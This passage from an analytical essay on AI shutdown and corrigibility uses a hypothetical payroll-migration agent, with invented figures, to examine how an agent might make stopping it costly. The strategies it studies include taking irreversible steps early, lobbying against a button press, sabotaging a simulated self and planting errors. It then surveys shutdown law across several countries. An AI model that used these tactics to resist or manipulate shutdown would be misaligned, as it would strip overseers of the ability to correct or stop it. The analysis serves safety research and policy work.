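Critics have also pointed out that the agent would bet as if the button's state had nothing to do with whether a person pressed it, so it could lose money to anyone who knew the two were connected. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agent does not try to keep the button working or protect the people who might press it.

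A real principal may want to stop an agent at any time. The proposed extension has one part for each moment when someone might first press the button, plus one for the case where nobody does. If the firm could stop the payroll agent after any of 1,000 records, there would be 1,001 parts, each with a veto. The part for a stop one second from now might veto locking the old system, even though the lock protects the rest of the move. That would depend on how u₂ scored the lock, and a lock that expired after ten minutes would be more likely to be approved than a permanent one.

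### Ranking the off-switch above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent a ranked list of objectives instead of two parts that bargain. From highest to lowest, they are to wait for human approval, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, limit its impact on the world, and do the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores,

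α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

with the weights far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the others. If task scores lie between −B and B, and c is the size of the smallest impact that counts, one condition is

α₄ × c > 2B × α₅.

With B = 1 and c = 0.1, limiting impact must be weighted more than 20 times as heavily as the task. The ε in Theorem 6 then can't be traded for a larger δ, provided the higher-weighted scores reflect the damage. Any subagent inherits all five objectives.

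Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy is always to wait for approval, leave the off-switch working, tell the truth and choose a first action with no measured impact. If the agent has learned the scores imperfectly, its chance of failure is at most proportional to its errors. Unlike the Wentworth–Lorell design, Nayebi's directly protects the switch and doesn't require the agent to act on a false belief about it.

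The agent has to ask before everything it does, which in the payroll move means either 1,000 requests or one so broad that the staff learn little from it. The proof that people benefit on balance also assumes that they refuse permission whenever stopping would be better, and that a shutdown at the outset does no harm. The second assumption holds for the payroll agent, because at the outset it hasn't locked anything yet, but the difficult stop comes later, at record 400.

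The definition of shutdown causes a bigger problem for preparation. In the version Nayebi presented at a workshop in January 2026, the agent counts as shut down whenever it is off, whatever the state of the rest of the world. It would count as shut down even if it left a payroll system locked with a pay run pending. The impact objective might discourage the lock, but only if someone had included a measure that detected it. That objective also uses a stepwise baseline, so the agent would gain nothing by cancelling a pay run it had already scheduled.

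Nayebi extends the guarantees to tasks with many steps, but the conditions are very restrictive. Let γ be the value the agent gives to a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. The theorem requires three safety margins each to exceed

2M × γ/(1 − γ),

where M is the sum of the four safety weights plus Bα₅. One of the margins can be no larger than α₄, and M is more than 4α₄, because α₄ is the smallest of the safety weights. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which means γ < 1/9. An agent that cares so little about the next round has hardly any reason to prepare for a stop hundreds of steps away. The limit on the chance of failure also grows quickly. For any γ below 1/9, ten rounds multiply the effect of the agent's errors by more than 400 million, so the theorem guarantees little unless those errors are minute.

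The 2025 version calls the framework implementable, but the workshop version says it isn't a ready-made solution for current language models, because someone still has to find out how to learn the five scores.

The veto seems more promising for preparing for a stop, although its proofs are weaker, because the shutdown part judges a whole plan by the state a stop would leave, whereas Nayebi's agent judges one step at a time. But the shutdown part can protect only what u₂ measures, so somebody would still have to write down that payroll should end up unlocked, with no unconfirmed pay run. A firm using today's agents can enforce both conditions without changing what the agent values, by having the harness reject any lock without an expiry time and any pay run that staff don't have to confirm.

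## When an agent gains by making the stop costly

An agent that doesn't care whether anyone stops it may leave the old payroll system locked because it gains nothing by unlocking it. An agent that wants to finish may go further and switch the old system off before the new one is ready. The head of payroll would hesitate before typing "stop", and the agent would be more likely to complete the move. It could obey every stop request and still benefit, because it would receive fewer of them.

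### A model of the incentive

A small model makes this easier to follow. It is an illustration with invented figures, not a result from the literature.

Let K be the stop cost, and let h be the net loss the principal expects if the agent continues. The principal stops the agent when h is greater than K. While planning its work, the agent doesn't know h, because h depends on what the principal notices later. It knows only F(x), the probability that h will be x or less, so it expects to finish with probability F(K).

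If the agent values finishing at v and being stopped at u, its expected score is

u + F(K) × (v − u).

Raising the stop cost by Δ, at a price c to the agent, pays when

[F(K + Δ) − F(K)] × (v − u) > c.

The square brackets hold the probability that the principal's concern will justify a stop at the old cost but not at the new one.

Suppose h is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and stopping the payroll move costs 20. The agent can raise that cost to 60 by switching off the old system early, because staff would have to reinstall it before they could use it to pay anyone. This lowers the chance of a stop from 80% to 40%. If v − u is 10, the agent gains 4 − c.

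The firm's expected loss rises with the stop cost, even though the head of payroll makes the sensible choice every time. At a stop cost of 20, the firm stops the agent 80% of the time and loses 20 each time. Otherwise it accepts a loss that averages 10, so its expected loss is 18. At a stop cost of 60, it stops the agent only 40% of the time, losing 60 each time, and accepts an average loss of 30 otherwise. Its expected loss is then 42, an increase of 24.

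The agent gains most when the principal has moderate doubts, which are probably common in ordinary supervision. If h were always below 10 or above 90, raising the stop cost from 20 to 60 would not change any decisions.

An agent can also avoid being stopped by working well, which lowers h. Conitzer warns that people may be tempted to keep enjoying an AI's benefits when they ought to shut it down, but those benefits are real. In this model, switching off the old system early never leaves the firm better off.

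Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition rules this behaviour out. A human is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever letting the agent proceed has negative expected utility. Carey and Everitt show that people benefit from an agent that is obedient and cautious and keeps the human vigilant. The payroll agent obeys and deceives nobody, but it isn't cautious, because stopping it leaves the firm with a loss. A head of payroll who would lose 60 by stopping the agent will let it continue at an expected loss of 50, so the human isn't vigilant either.

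Raising the stop cost also fits the first theorem in *Corrigibility*. Soares and colleagues prove that if an agent's score for shutting down is low enough, it will accept some loss to make a press of the shutdown button less likely. Their examples of such actions are deceiving the programmers and physically blocking the button. An agent that raises the stop cost makes a press less likely without interfering with the button, because it gives people a good reason not to press it.

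More useful agents may have a stronger motive. Perez describes theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which patience and the ability to discriminate among options can strengthen an agent's incentive to manipulate its shutdown button. A patient payroll agent would also count the work it could do next month and next year. If that raised v − u to 50, switching off the old system early would be worth 20 to it instead of 4.

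### What each reading of "stop" rewards

If "stop" means an immediate halt, the stop cost is the damage caused by freezing everything. The agent can raise it by spending more time in states where a halt would be dangerous. It could move the records in batches of 50 and unlock the old system after each batch, which would give the head of payroll frequent chances to stop it with little damage. Keeping the system locked for the whole move removes those chances. It is also quicker, so c is negative, and the agent might choose it even if it had no wish to avoid a stop.

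An agent that must reach a safe state before stopping gains by making that state slower to reach. If a faulty agent does 2 units of harm a minute, a 5-minute wind-down adds 10 to the stop cost and a 30-minute one adds 60. The agent may also get some of its task done during the wind-down. If it can persuade people that the only safe state is one with all 1,000 records in the new system, u becomes equal to v. It then has no reason to avoid stop requests, because it finishes the task either way. A firm deadline for the wind-down limits both effects.

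When the agent must undo its work, it gains by taking irreversible steps early, which makes its plan hard to abort. For example, it could email everyone about their new payslips before copying any records, and erase each original as soon as it had made a copy.

Penalizing the agent when its work has to be undone gives it more reason to avoid a stop, because the penalty applies only if someone stops it and so lowers u. With a fixed penalty of 5, v − u rises to 15, and switching off the old system early is worth 6 to the agent instead of 4.

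A charge that grows with the cost of undoing is not much better. If the agent has to pay half the stop cost whenever the firm stops it, it gains nothing by raising that cost from 20 to 60. But if it can raise the cost to 100, the firm will never stop it, so it will never pay. Raising the cost to 100 is worth 16 to the agent, compared with 8 if there were no charge.

Rewarding the agent generously for undoing its work causes the opposite problem. If being stopped is worth 12 and finishing is worth 10, the agent prefers to be stopped. This gives it a good reason to keep the cost of stopping low, but also a reason to raise h, the chance of a stop. It might put a few wrong bank details where the payroll staff will notice them. Soares and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem and warn that such an agent might deliberately cause harm in order to be stopped.

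Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, think developers can manage this. Like Conitzer, they propose AIs that seek their own shutdown. They imagine one that should draw cute animals but draws disturbing pictures so that people will turn it off. To prevent this, they suggest a "slow shutdown", which cuts the AI's computing power until it is almost off and too weak to manipulate anyone. Misbehaving then becomes a worse route to shutdown than doing the work. A payroll firm could use a slow shutdown without leaving a faulty agent in charge if it revoked the agent's access at once and delayed only the final switch-off.

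Goldstein and Robinson add that their kind of AI fails safely, so developers can correct the next version. That is reasonable when a failure produces unpleasant pictures, but with payroll, wages might already have gone to the wrong accounts in the first failure.

Setting u exactly equal to v removes both motives, but the balance is hard to keep. Soares and colleagues note that an indifferent agent that wins the lottery has a new reason to avoid shutdown, and that the balance has to be more exact when the agent loses little utility by manipulating. In the payroll example, a gap of 2.5 between v and u is harmless if switching off the old system lowers the agent's utility by 1, but the gap can be no more than 0.25 if it lowers it by 0.1.

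### Holtman's car factory

Koen Holtman tested balances like this in simulations for *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, first published in 2019. A perfectly informed agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. People gradually turn against petrol cars, and after step 6 they press a button that changes the value of a petrol car to −2. The agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

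The agent always obeyed the button, but whenever it had any lobbying power, it also lobbied to delay the press. At the highest levels of that power, the people never pressed the button during the factory's lifetime. Holtman then varied the value of electric cars after the press. The agent lobbied for delay at a value of 1.5, lobbied for an earlier press at 2.5, and did not lobby at exactly 2.

Designers would have to know that figure before starting the agent. If people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about that too. Holtman's solution is a form of utility indifference in which the agent calculates its own compensation when the button is pressed. The compensation is what the agent would have gained by carrying on, minus what it now expects under the new goals. With this correction, the agent did not lobby at any level of power that Holtman tested.

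Several other incentives remained. The corrected agent was indifferent to pressing or disabling the button when doing so didn't affect production. It took either action if that raised production by 1% in that step, and left the button alone if it lowered production by 1%. Holtman recommends making the button hard to reach, which would help in practice. But a corrected payroll agent would probably still switch off the old payroll system early if that made the move 1% faster.

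The corrected agent also invested as if nobody would ever press the button. In one run, it interrupted production at step 6 to build a better petrol-car line, which it never used because the press came right after. In another, it would not make even one fewer car to protect the equipment it would need for electric cars. That equipment failed a few steps after the press, and the factory then produced nothing. A payroll agent with the same priorities would have no reason to keep the old system in working order.

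Holtman fixed the equipment problem with a penalty of 10,000 whenever the agent's prospects after a press fell below a set minimum. The penalty also stopped the agent from building a second petrol-car line that would not respond to the button. It did not stop the agent from building a line that made only petrol engines, because the penalty depended on a score that counted complete cars. Holtman also tried applying only 90% of the correction. The agent then avoided building the second line without a stop function but resumed a little lobbying.

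The correction itself created a loophole. The agent could raise its reward at the press by lowering the value it calculated for working under the new goals. It built a device that would sabotage electric-car production if it detected an agent running on those goals alone. The real agent never triggered the device because its own goals included the correction, but the imaginary agent in the calculation did. This raised the reward, and the real agent lobbied for an earlier press to receive it sooner. The loophole had not shown up in earlier simulations. Holtman found it only while trying to prove that the design worked, and closed it in a revised design.

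These results come from a toy world with a perfectly informed agent, so they can't show how often a real agent would do such things. They do add simulated cases to Soares and colleagues' proof that an indifferent agent won't protect its ability to stop.

### Entanglement without a motive

A task is entangled when stopping it would harm people because systems they rely on have come to depend on it. This can happen without anyone, including the agent, intending it. Suppose the firm keeps the payroll agent on to run the new system. Over two years, the pension provider and the tax office start taking data from it, the firm cancels its licence for the old software, and the two employees who knew how to run payroll by hand retire. Each step saves money, but together they raise the stop cost from 20 to 90.

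Shavit and colleagues ask, as an open question for OpenAI and the rest of the industry, how realistic it is that an agent could become so much a part of critical infrastructure, "including unintentionally", that shutting it down would cost too much. They compare this to the banking system and the electric grid, which nobody can shut down without very large costs. They also ask which warning signs might appear early enough for someone to intervene.

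One possible sign is how much disruption a stop causes, if somebody measures it regularly. The firm could switch the agent off for a day each quarter and see what breaks. If each test takes longer to recover from than the last, the firm has a warning while it can still manage a stop. But a test on a quiet day may miss problems that would occur on payday, and the firm may drop the tests when it most needs them, once they become disruptive.

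Observers may be unable to tell whether an agent deliberately made its task hard to stop. It might have switched off the old system early to avoid a stop or to save licence fees, and a language model's own explanation may not reveal which. The reason still affects what will help, because making an agent indifferent to being stopped removes the motive to avoid a stop but doesn't solve the problems with pension data and retired staff.

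Some of what an agent starts may come to belong to other people. Holtman imagines that the car-factory agent has founded and paid for a hobby club, whose members enjoy building petrol engines for its cars. Once someone presses the stop button, the agent will probably stop paying. It is less clear whether the agent may disband the club, or must prevent the members from starting another with their own money. Holtman suggests drawing boundaries in advance, perhaps modelled on property rights, so that "stop" applies only to what the agent owns. That would protect the club, but anything harmful that the agent had given away would also keep running.

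The person who decides whether to stop an agent may not be the one who bears the losses. Holtman notes that behaviour the public objects to may still be profitable for an agent's owners, who then have little reason to stop it. Shavit and colleagues suggest deciding early how far developers, deployers and users will be liable for harm an agent causes after they have lost control of it. They also want both the company that runs the agent and the owner of the computers it runs on to be able to switch it off. Liability would give a firm a reason to notice that its agent is becoming more costly to stop, but only if the firm expects to still exist when it would have to pay.

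### How strong is the motive?

All of this assumes that an agent prefers finishing to being stopped, which Thorstad thinks people accept too easily. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* is about whether we could stop an AI that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. The usual argument for expecting this preference is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running. Thorstad replies that agents may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on can serve one goal and damage the others, so we can't infer what the agent will do until someone specifies its goals and their weights.

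Thornley's more precise theorem implies that an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects without the press to what it expects after one. Thorstad responds with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it, but being told to drop it changes that preference. Similarly, an AI that receives a stop request learns that the people asking have probably seen a danger. It may also prefer complying with the request to defying it. Either could make v lower than u once the request has arrived.

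This is a good reply about what an agent does after a stop request. It is less effective against rising stop costs, because the agent chooses when to switch off the old system before anyone has asked it to stop. But an agent that respects the firm's interests would take them into account at that stage too. Suppose it subtracts w points from its own score for each unit the firm loses. Switching off the old system early raises the firm's expected loss by 24, so the agent's gain becomes

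4 − 24w − c.

If w is more than one-sixth, the agent is better off leaving the old system on, even if switching it off is free. A modest concern for the firm is therefore enough to make leaving it on the better choice, which supports Thorstad's view.

Concern for the firm can backfire if the agent is overconfident. An agent certain that its work is faultless would see every stop as a mistake that costs the firm 20. If it could raise the stop cost to 100, nobody would stop it, and by its own estimate it would have saved the firm an expected loss of 16. To avoid this, the agent has to respect the principal's judgement as well as the principal's interests.

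Thorstad also criticises a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in situations unlike their training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. They can take any set that favours shutdown in a new situation and swap two of its rewards to get a set that makes a patient agent avoid shutdown. If there are many ways to stay on, most of the possible agents avoid shutdown. Thorstad finds it implausible that all the sets are equally likely, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

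That objection seems right for situations that resemble ones from an agent's training. But Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more could be worthwhile. An agent that has rarely been stopped in training may have learned very little about keeping its work in a state where stopping causes little loss.

Thorstad's conclusion also covers only whether agents would resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad doesn't expect sceptics to deny that some systems resist shutdown in some situations. An agent could care enough about people to avoid wiping them out but too little about a payroll department to keep an old system running for another week.

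If the motive is weak, strong measures against it may do more harm than good. Thorstad's example is a method by Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In a small grid world, an agent has two moves to collect coins but can extend the game to five moves by going to a button. An ordinary agent extends the game if that brings in more coins. The trained agent chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer game offers. A payroll agent trained this way would have no reason to entangle its task in order to keep running, but if its session were about to expire at record 400, it would be as likely to let the session expire as to renew it. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one.

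### Ignoring the stop cost

A principal can remove the motive by refusing to count added stop costs. Suppose the head of payroll will stop the agent whenever h exceeds 20, the original stop cost, even if stopping costs more by then. Switching off the old system early no longer affects the chance of a stop, so the agent loses c and gains nothing.

This policy is hard to keep to. If h is 30 and stopping now costs 60, the head of payroll can save the firm 30 by backing down, and the policy will not deter an agent that expects this. An automatic rule would be more convincing. Shavit and colleagues suggest shutting agents down automatically when signs of risk cross a threshold, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall in prices.

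An automatic rule can't allow for circumstances that its designers left out. Shavit and colleagues mention a malfunctioning agent that is also helping in a life-threatening emergency. When entanglement is accidental, the rule also adds to the firm's losses without deterring anything, because the agent had no motive to deter. If the stop cost has drifted up to 60, always stopping at 20 gives the firm an expected loss of 50, compared with 42 if it weighs each case. Ignoring the stop cost therefore suits tasks where a bad stop costs the principal money, but not tasks in a hospital.

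### Charging for added stop cost

The principal could instead charge the agent λ points for each unit it adds to the stop cost. The agent pays whether or not anyone stops it, so v and u fall by the same amount and the gap between them stays at 10. This avoids the problem with charging for undoing. Raising the stop cost from 20 to 60 no longer pays if

40λ + c ≥ 4.

If the agent loses 1 by switching off the old system, λ must be at least 0.075. If it loses nothing, λ must be at least 0.1.

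To set the right charge, the principal has to estimate F. Suppose h has an 80% chance of falling between 20 and 30. Raising the stop cost by only 10 then gains the agent 8 points, so λ has to be 0.8, eight times as high. A charge that high would also discourage useful work, since someone has to switch off the old system eventually. The principal could reduce this problem by charging for each day the stop cost stays high, which would give the agent a reason to leave the switch-off until the end.

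Soares and colleagues have a more basic objection to penalties. They argue that penalizing deception gives an agent that still wants to deceive people a reason to search for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They consider running such a search dangerous even if it is likely to fail. They compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that never has the motive to deceive.

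The same could happen when an agent gains by making a stop more disruptive. If the firm penalizes it for locks and deleted backups, the agent might take over more and more of the staff's routine work until nobody remembers how to do it. No single measurement would show how much more disruptive a stop had become. In Holtman's simulation, an agent sabotaged an imaginary version of itself, which shows how odd a loophole can be.

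Very large penalties can cause other problems. To make one agent resist bribes, Holtman gave it a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function. The agent then accepted only much larger bribes, but Holtman warns that too high a penalty could make an agent devote a lot of resources to protection against things like meteorites. It could also make the agent easy to blackmail, since it would give in to even an unconvincing threat. A payroll agent with a huge penalty for making a stop more costly might similarly refuse to switch off the old system at all.

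For these reasons a charge is probably best as a supplement. It can lead an agent to choose the easier to stop of two ordinary ways of working, such as working in batches instead of holding one long lock, but it is a poor defence against an agent determined to stay on.

### Asking before irreversible steps

An agent could be required to get a person's approval before any step that would make stopping much harder, such as switching off the old system, erasing the originals or cancelling the software licence. This works against both deliberate and accidental entanglement, because the reviewer looks at the step's effect and doesn't have to guess the agent's reasons.

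Shavit and colleagues worry that approval can turn into a "rubber stamp", and ask whether minimum review times would help. Reviewers also need enough context to understand what they are approving, and the agent may supply much of it. An agent trying to get the old system switched off can truthfully report that the system costs €3,000 a month, but leave out that reinstalling it would take two weeks.

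Entanglement can also build up in steps that each seem too small to refuse. If the agent raises the stop cost by 1 unit at a time, each step gains it only 0.1 points, but 40 steps take the stop cost from 20 to 60. The reviewer should therefore see a running total and refuse any change that would take it over a limit agreed at the start. The total must also include changes outside the agent's control, such as the retirement of experienced staff.

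### Exit plans and the example of banks

The firm can also lower the stop cost by preparing for a stop in advance. Suppose it has a tested plan for reinstalling the old payroll system that would cut the stop cost from 60 to 25. Switching the system off early then gains the agent only 0.5 points, minus c, provided the head of payroll believes the plan will work. If the head of payroll thinks it is only 50% likely to work, the expected stop cost is 42.5, and the agent gains 2.25 points. If nobody believes it will work, the agent gains the full 4.

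Large banks already have to make plans like this, because a bank whose collapse would hurt everyone can expect the government to rescue it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires big banks in the United States to write resolution plans, often called living wills, that explain how they could be wound up in an orderly way if they failed. According to the Federal Reserve (2025), the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign ones had to submit plans by 1 July 2025.

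Regulators review the plans and sometimes find problems. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Finds No Shortcomings in Wall Street Banks' Living Wills* (2026) reports that they found weaknesses related to derivatives, a type of financial contract, in the 2023 plans of four large banks. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) reports no shortcomings in the 2025 plans.

A plan can pass a review and still go unused. Zhang (2026) points out that banks, lawyers and regulators had spent many hours on living wills, and on a separate procedure for the government to take over a very large, failing financial firm. But in March 2023, when a run on Silicon Valley Bank started a panic, "nobody seemed to bother" with either. People in a crisis may not trust a plan that nobody has used, or may not want to be the first to try it.

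US regulators now disagree about whether resolution plans are worth the effort. Gould heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. In a January 2026 speech, he complained that the requirement had created an industry (OCC, 2026). Hill (2026), in *OCC's Gould Takes Aim At Resolution Planning 'Industry'*, reports that Gould called for a sweeping rethink, which might end the plans that banks file with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Suska (2017), in *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime*, notes that most scholars who had commented on the plans thought they did not solve the problem of banks that are "too big to fail", but still defends them as a pragmatic reform.

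New Consensus, a policy group, wants to extend this kind of planning to AI. It would treat major AI and computing providers as institutions whose disorderly failure threatens the whole economy, and turn those that fail into public research utilities so that essential infrastructure keeps running. That makes sense if a provider has run out of money, but if the problem is the agent itself, keeping it running under a new owner doesn't help, and the plan has to provide another way to do the agent's work.

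A payroll firm can test its exit plan much more thoroughly than a bank can. The firm can switch the agent off for a month and pay everyone from the old system, but no regulator would close a large bank for a month to test its living will.

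## What laws, developers and technical standards require

Large US banks have to plan for their own failure. Perez finds no similar requirement that hospitals, banks or utilities keep essential services going when someone stops the AI they depend on. The laws that mention stopping AI mostly deal with whether somebody can stop it, and seldom with what state things should be in afterward.

### The European Union's "safe state"

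Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, lending and education. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must give the people overseeing it a stop button or an equivalent way to interrupt it, and the interrupted system must be able to "come to a halt in a safe state".

Article 14's wording favours a wind-down wherever an immediate halt would be unsafe. But the Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one, and it isn't clear whose state has to be safe. If only the AI system's own state matters, an agent moving payroll records could comply by saving its files and switching off, leaving the old payroll system locked. If the requirement also covers everything the agent has been working on, the agent would have to unlock that system first. The second interpretation fits the article's purpose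 better, since human oversight is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. However, Article 14 might not cover this agent, because copying records between systems probably isn't a high-risk use.

No public authority can press the stop button. The firm using the system must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed. Perez describes the rest of the arrangement as a chain of notifications. Providers have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died and two if it disrupts critical infrastructure, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

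The duty to make a system stoppable can also pass to a company that is less able to stop it. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider. The original developer, which may still be running the underlying model, has to help the new provider meet the Act's requirements, but the Act has no specific provision on helping to stop the system.

The stop-button requirement and the duty to suspend use were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into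 products. The delay gives a standards committee time to set out how companies can comply, possibly including what counts as a safe state.

Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, and the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The stop function for a factory robot's AI would then come under the same law as the robot's emergency stop, for which engineers already have detailed standards such as ISO 13850.

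### Shutdown powers in the United States and Korea

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and to state in advance the conditions under which they would do so. The bill defined a full shutdown as ending a model's training, its operation, and the operation of every derivative under the developer's control. The state legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September that year.

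A full shutdown, as defined, is close to an immediate halt. The definition covered a model and its derivatives but not the work that agents had started with them, so a developer could have completed a full shutdown while a customer's payroll stayed locked.

Perez notes that SB 1047 required developers to take into account the risk that a shutdown "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". The bill didn't specify how much weight to give that risk, so a developer might have used the clause to justify either a gradual shutdown or a delay. The more hospitals and power companies relied on a model, the stronger the case for leaving it on would have become. The clause could therefore have rewarded developers for embedding their models in critical infrastructure. Requiring them to reduce the potential disruption beforehand would have avoided some of these problems.

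The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House on 23 July 2026, is more graded. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown.

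The bill has not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which it would have to be reintroduced. The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers such a system to others, the system must also have earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

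Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the proposed bill would let the government step in after a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. It may therefore not apply to the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast, the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

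The bill doesn't require a safe state, but two provisions would help after a stop. Perez reports that the Secretary would have to consider requiring companies to be able to move an operation to a backup system or an earlier version. When the Secretary ordered a stop, the company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the records of its operation. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting.

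An order to stop a model would also halt the agents that run on it, wherever they were in their work. If the payroll agent used that model, it could stop at record 400 even though no one at the firm had asked it to.

In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had worried the government. Perez finds that laws on stopping AI contain almost nothing about this kind of staged return to service. A firm that depends on another company's model therefore needs a plan in case that model is withdrawn.

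South Korea already has an emergency shutdown power in a 2020 law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate a shutdown if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has "good cause" not to. The shutdown covers the technology's operation and the services it provides to others.

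This is in effect an immediate halt, since the provision doesn't mention a safe state or winding down. A hospital whose patients would die without the system might have good cause to delay, but the provision doesn't define "good cause". The power would not apply to the payroll move, because unpaid wages are not an imminent threat to anyone's life or body.

The Korean government can only recommend that developers build in the ability to shut down, so an agency might demand a shutdown that a company cannot carry out. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds no power to stop a running system and mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

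### Four types of stop and forty sets of rules

Perez sorts stops by what makes them difficult. Anyone present can use a simple stop, such as the button on an escalator, usually safely. A sequenced stop, as at a chemical plant, requires trained people to follow steps in a set order. A networked stop, as on a railway, also has to be coordinated with people elsewhere, because a passenger who pulls the alarm knows what is wrong in the carriage but only the controllers know which trains are coming up behind.

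Perez's example of a distributed stop is stopping an AI agent. The developer, the firm using the agent and the owner of the computers can each stop only part of it. The stop may need to be sequenced as carefully as a plant shutdown and coordinated as well as a railway stop. Unlike a train or a chemical process, the agent may also work against being stopped.

Perez's types cover how people carry out a stop but not what state it should leave things in. The companies in a distributed stop could therefore coordinate perfectly and still disagree about whether to freeze the payroll, put it in a safe state or undo the move.

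Perez examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI to see how far they deal with these difficulties. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it. Thirteen of the forty are similar US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. If those thirteen are counted as one, the proportion is seven out of 28.

The EU's AI Act and Korea's 2020 law are among the seven. The other five require the following:

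| Law | What has to stop | Closest reading of "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence (in force since March 2026) | After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can require this | A pause or a withdrawal, with no safe state specified |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI (in force since January 2026) | After an investigation, a minister can order a company to end or correct a breach of its safety duties | None, because the order is about the breach |
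| China, measures on generative AI (2023) | A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing and sending it, and remove it | A halt with some unwinding |
| China, measures on human-like AI services (2026) | A provider that finds a major security threat must limit functions or stop the service, and keep records | A halt that preserves evidence |
| California, AI Transparency Act (in operation since August 2026) | A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the required labelling of AI content | A halt to one customer's use |

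Only the AI Act, Korea's 2020 law and Vietnam's law provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The others provide for stopping a service, a customer's use of a system or a breach of the rules. Several of the remaining 33 texts cover dangerous incidents but give no one the power to stop them. California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027, require developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to escape their controls, but neither gives the recipient of the report authority to interrupt the model. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 recommends controls and audits but does not mention halting a system.

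None of the forty fully settles how the companies involved should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when they may restart. Each company controls different parts, so if a model provider cuts off the payroll agent before the firm has blocked the new system's pay run, 400 people may be paid through a system nobody is watching. The Chinese measures of 2026 partly deal with preservation by requiring providers to keep records. But an agent's records may be spread among several companies, and cutting the power can destroy some of them.

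To fill these gaps, Perez proposes that a plan made before the agent starts work should bind everyone whose help is needed to stop it. In an emergency, a public agency could also order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to interrupt particular activities. Each order would have to give reasons, expire after a short time unless renewed, and state the conditions for resuming.

Perez also wants the law to require a delay before some irreversible actions take effect, for example by holding a payment for a time or keeping deleted data recoverable. If the new payroll system held wages for an hour before sending them, staff could still cancel a pay run that the agent had left pending. The delay could do harm by making wages late, and Perez would limit such rules to actions whose potential harm justifies a delay. The firm could avoid late wages by submitting the pay run an hour earlier.

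### Who has to reverse an agent's actions

The companion report on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is non-binding guidance, but its principle that operators can "pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" an agent's actions is broader than any of these laws. The principle allows for halting, moving to a safe state and undoing started work, and also for telling the agent to continue differently.

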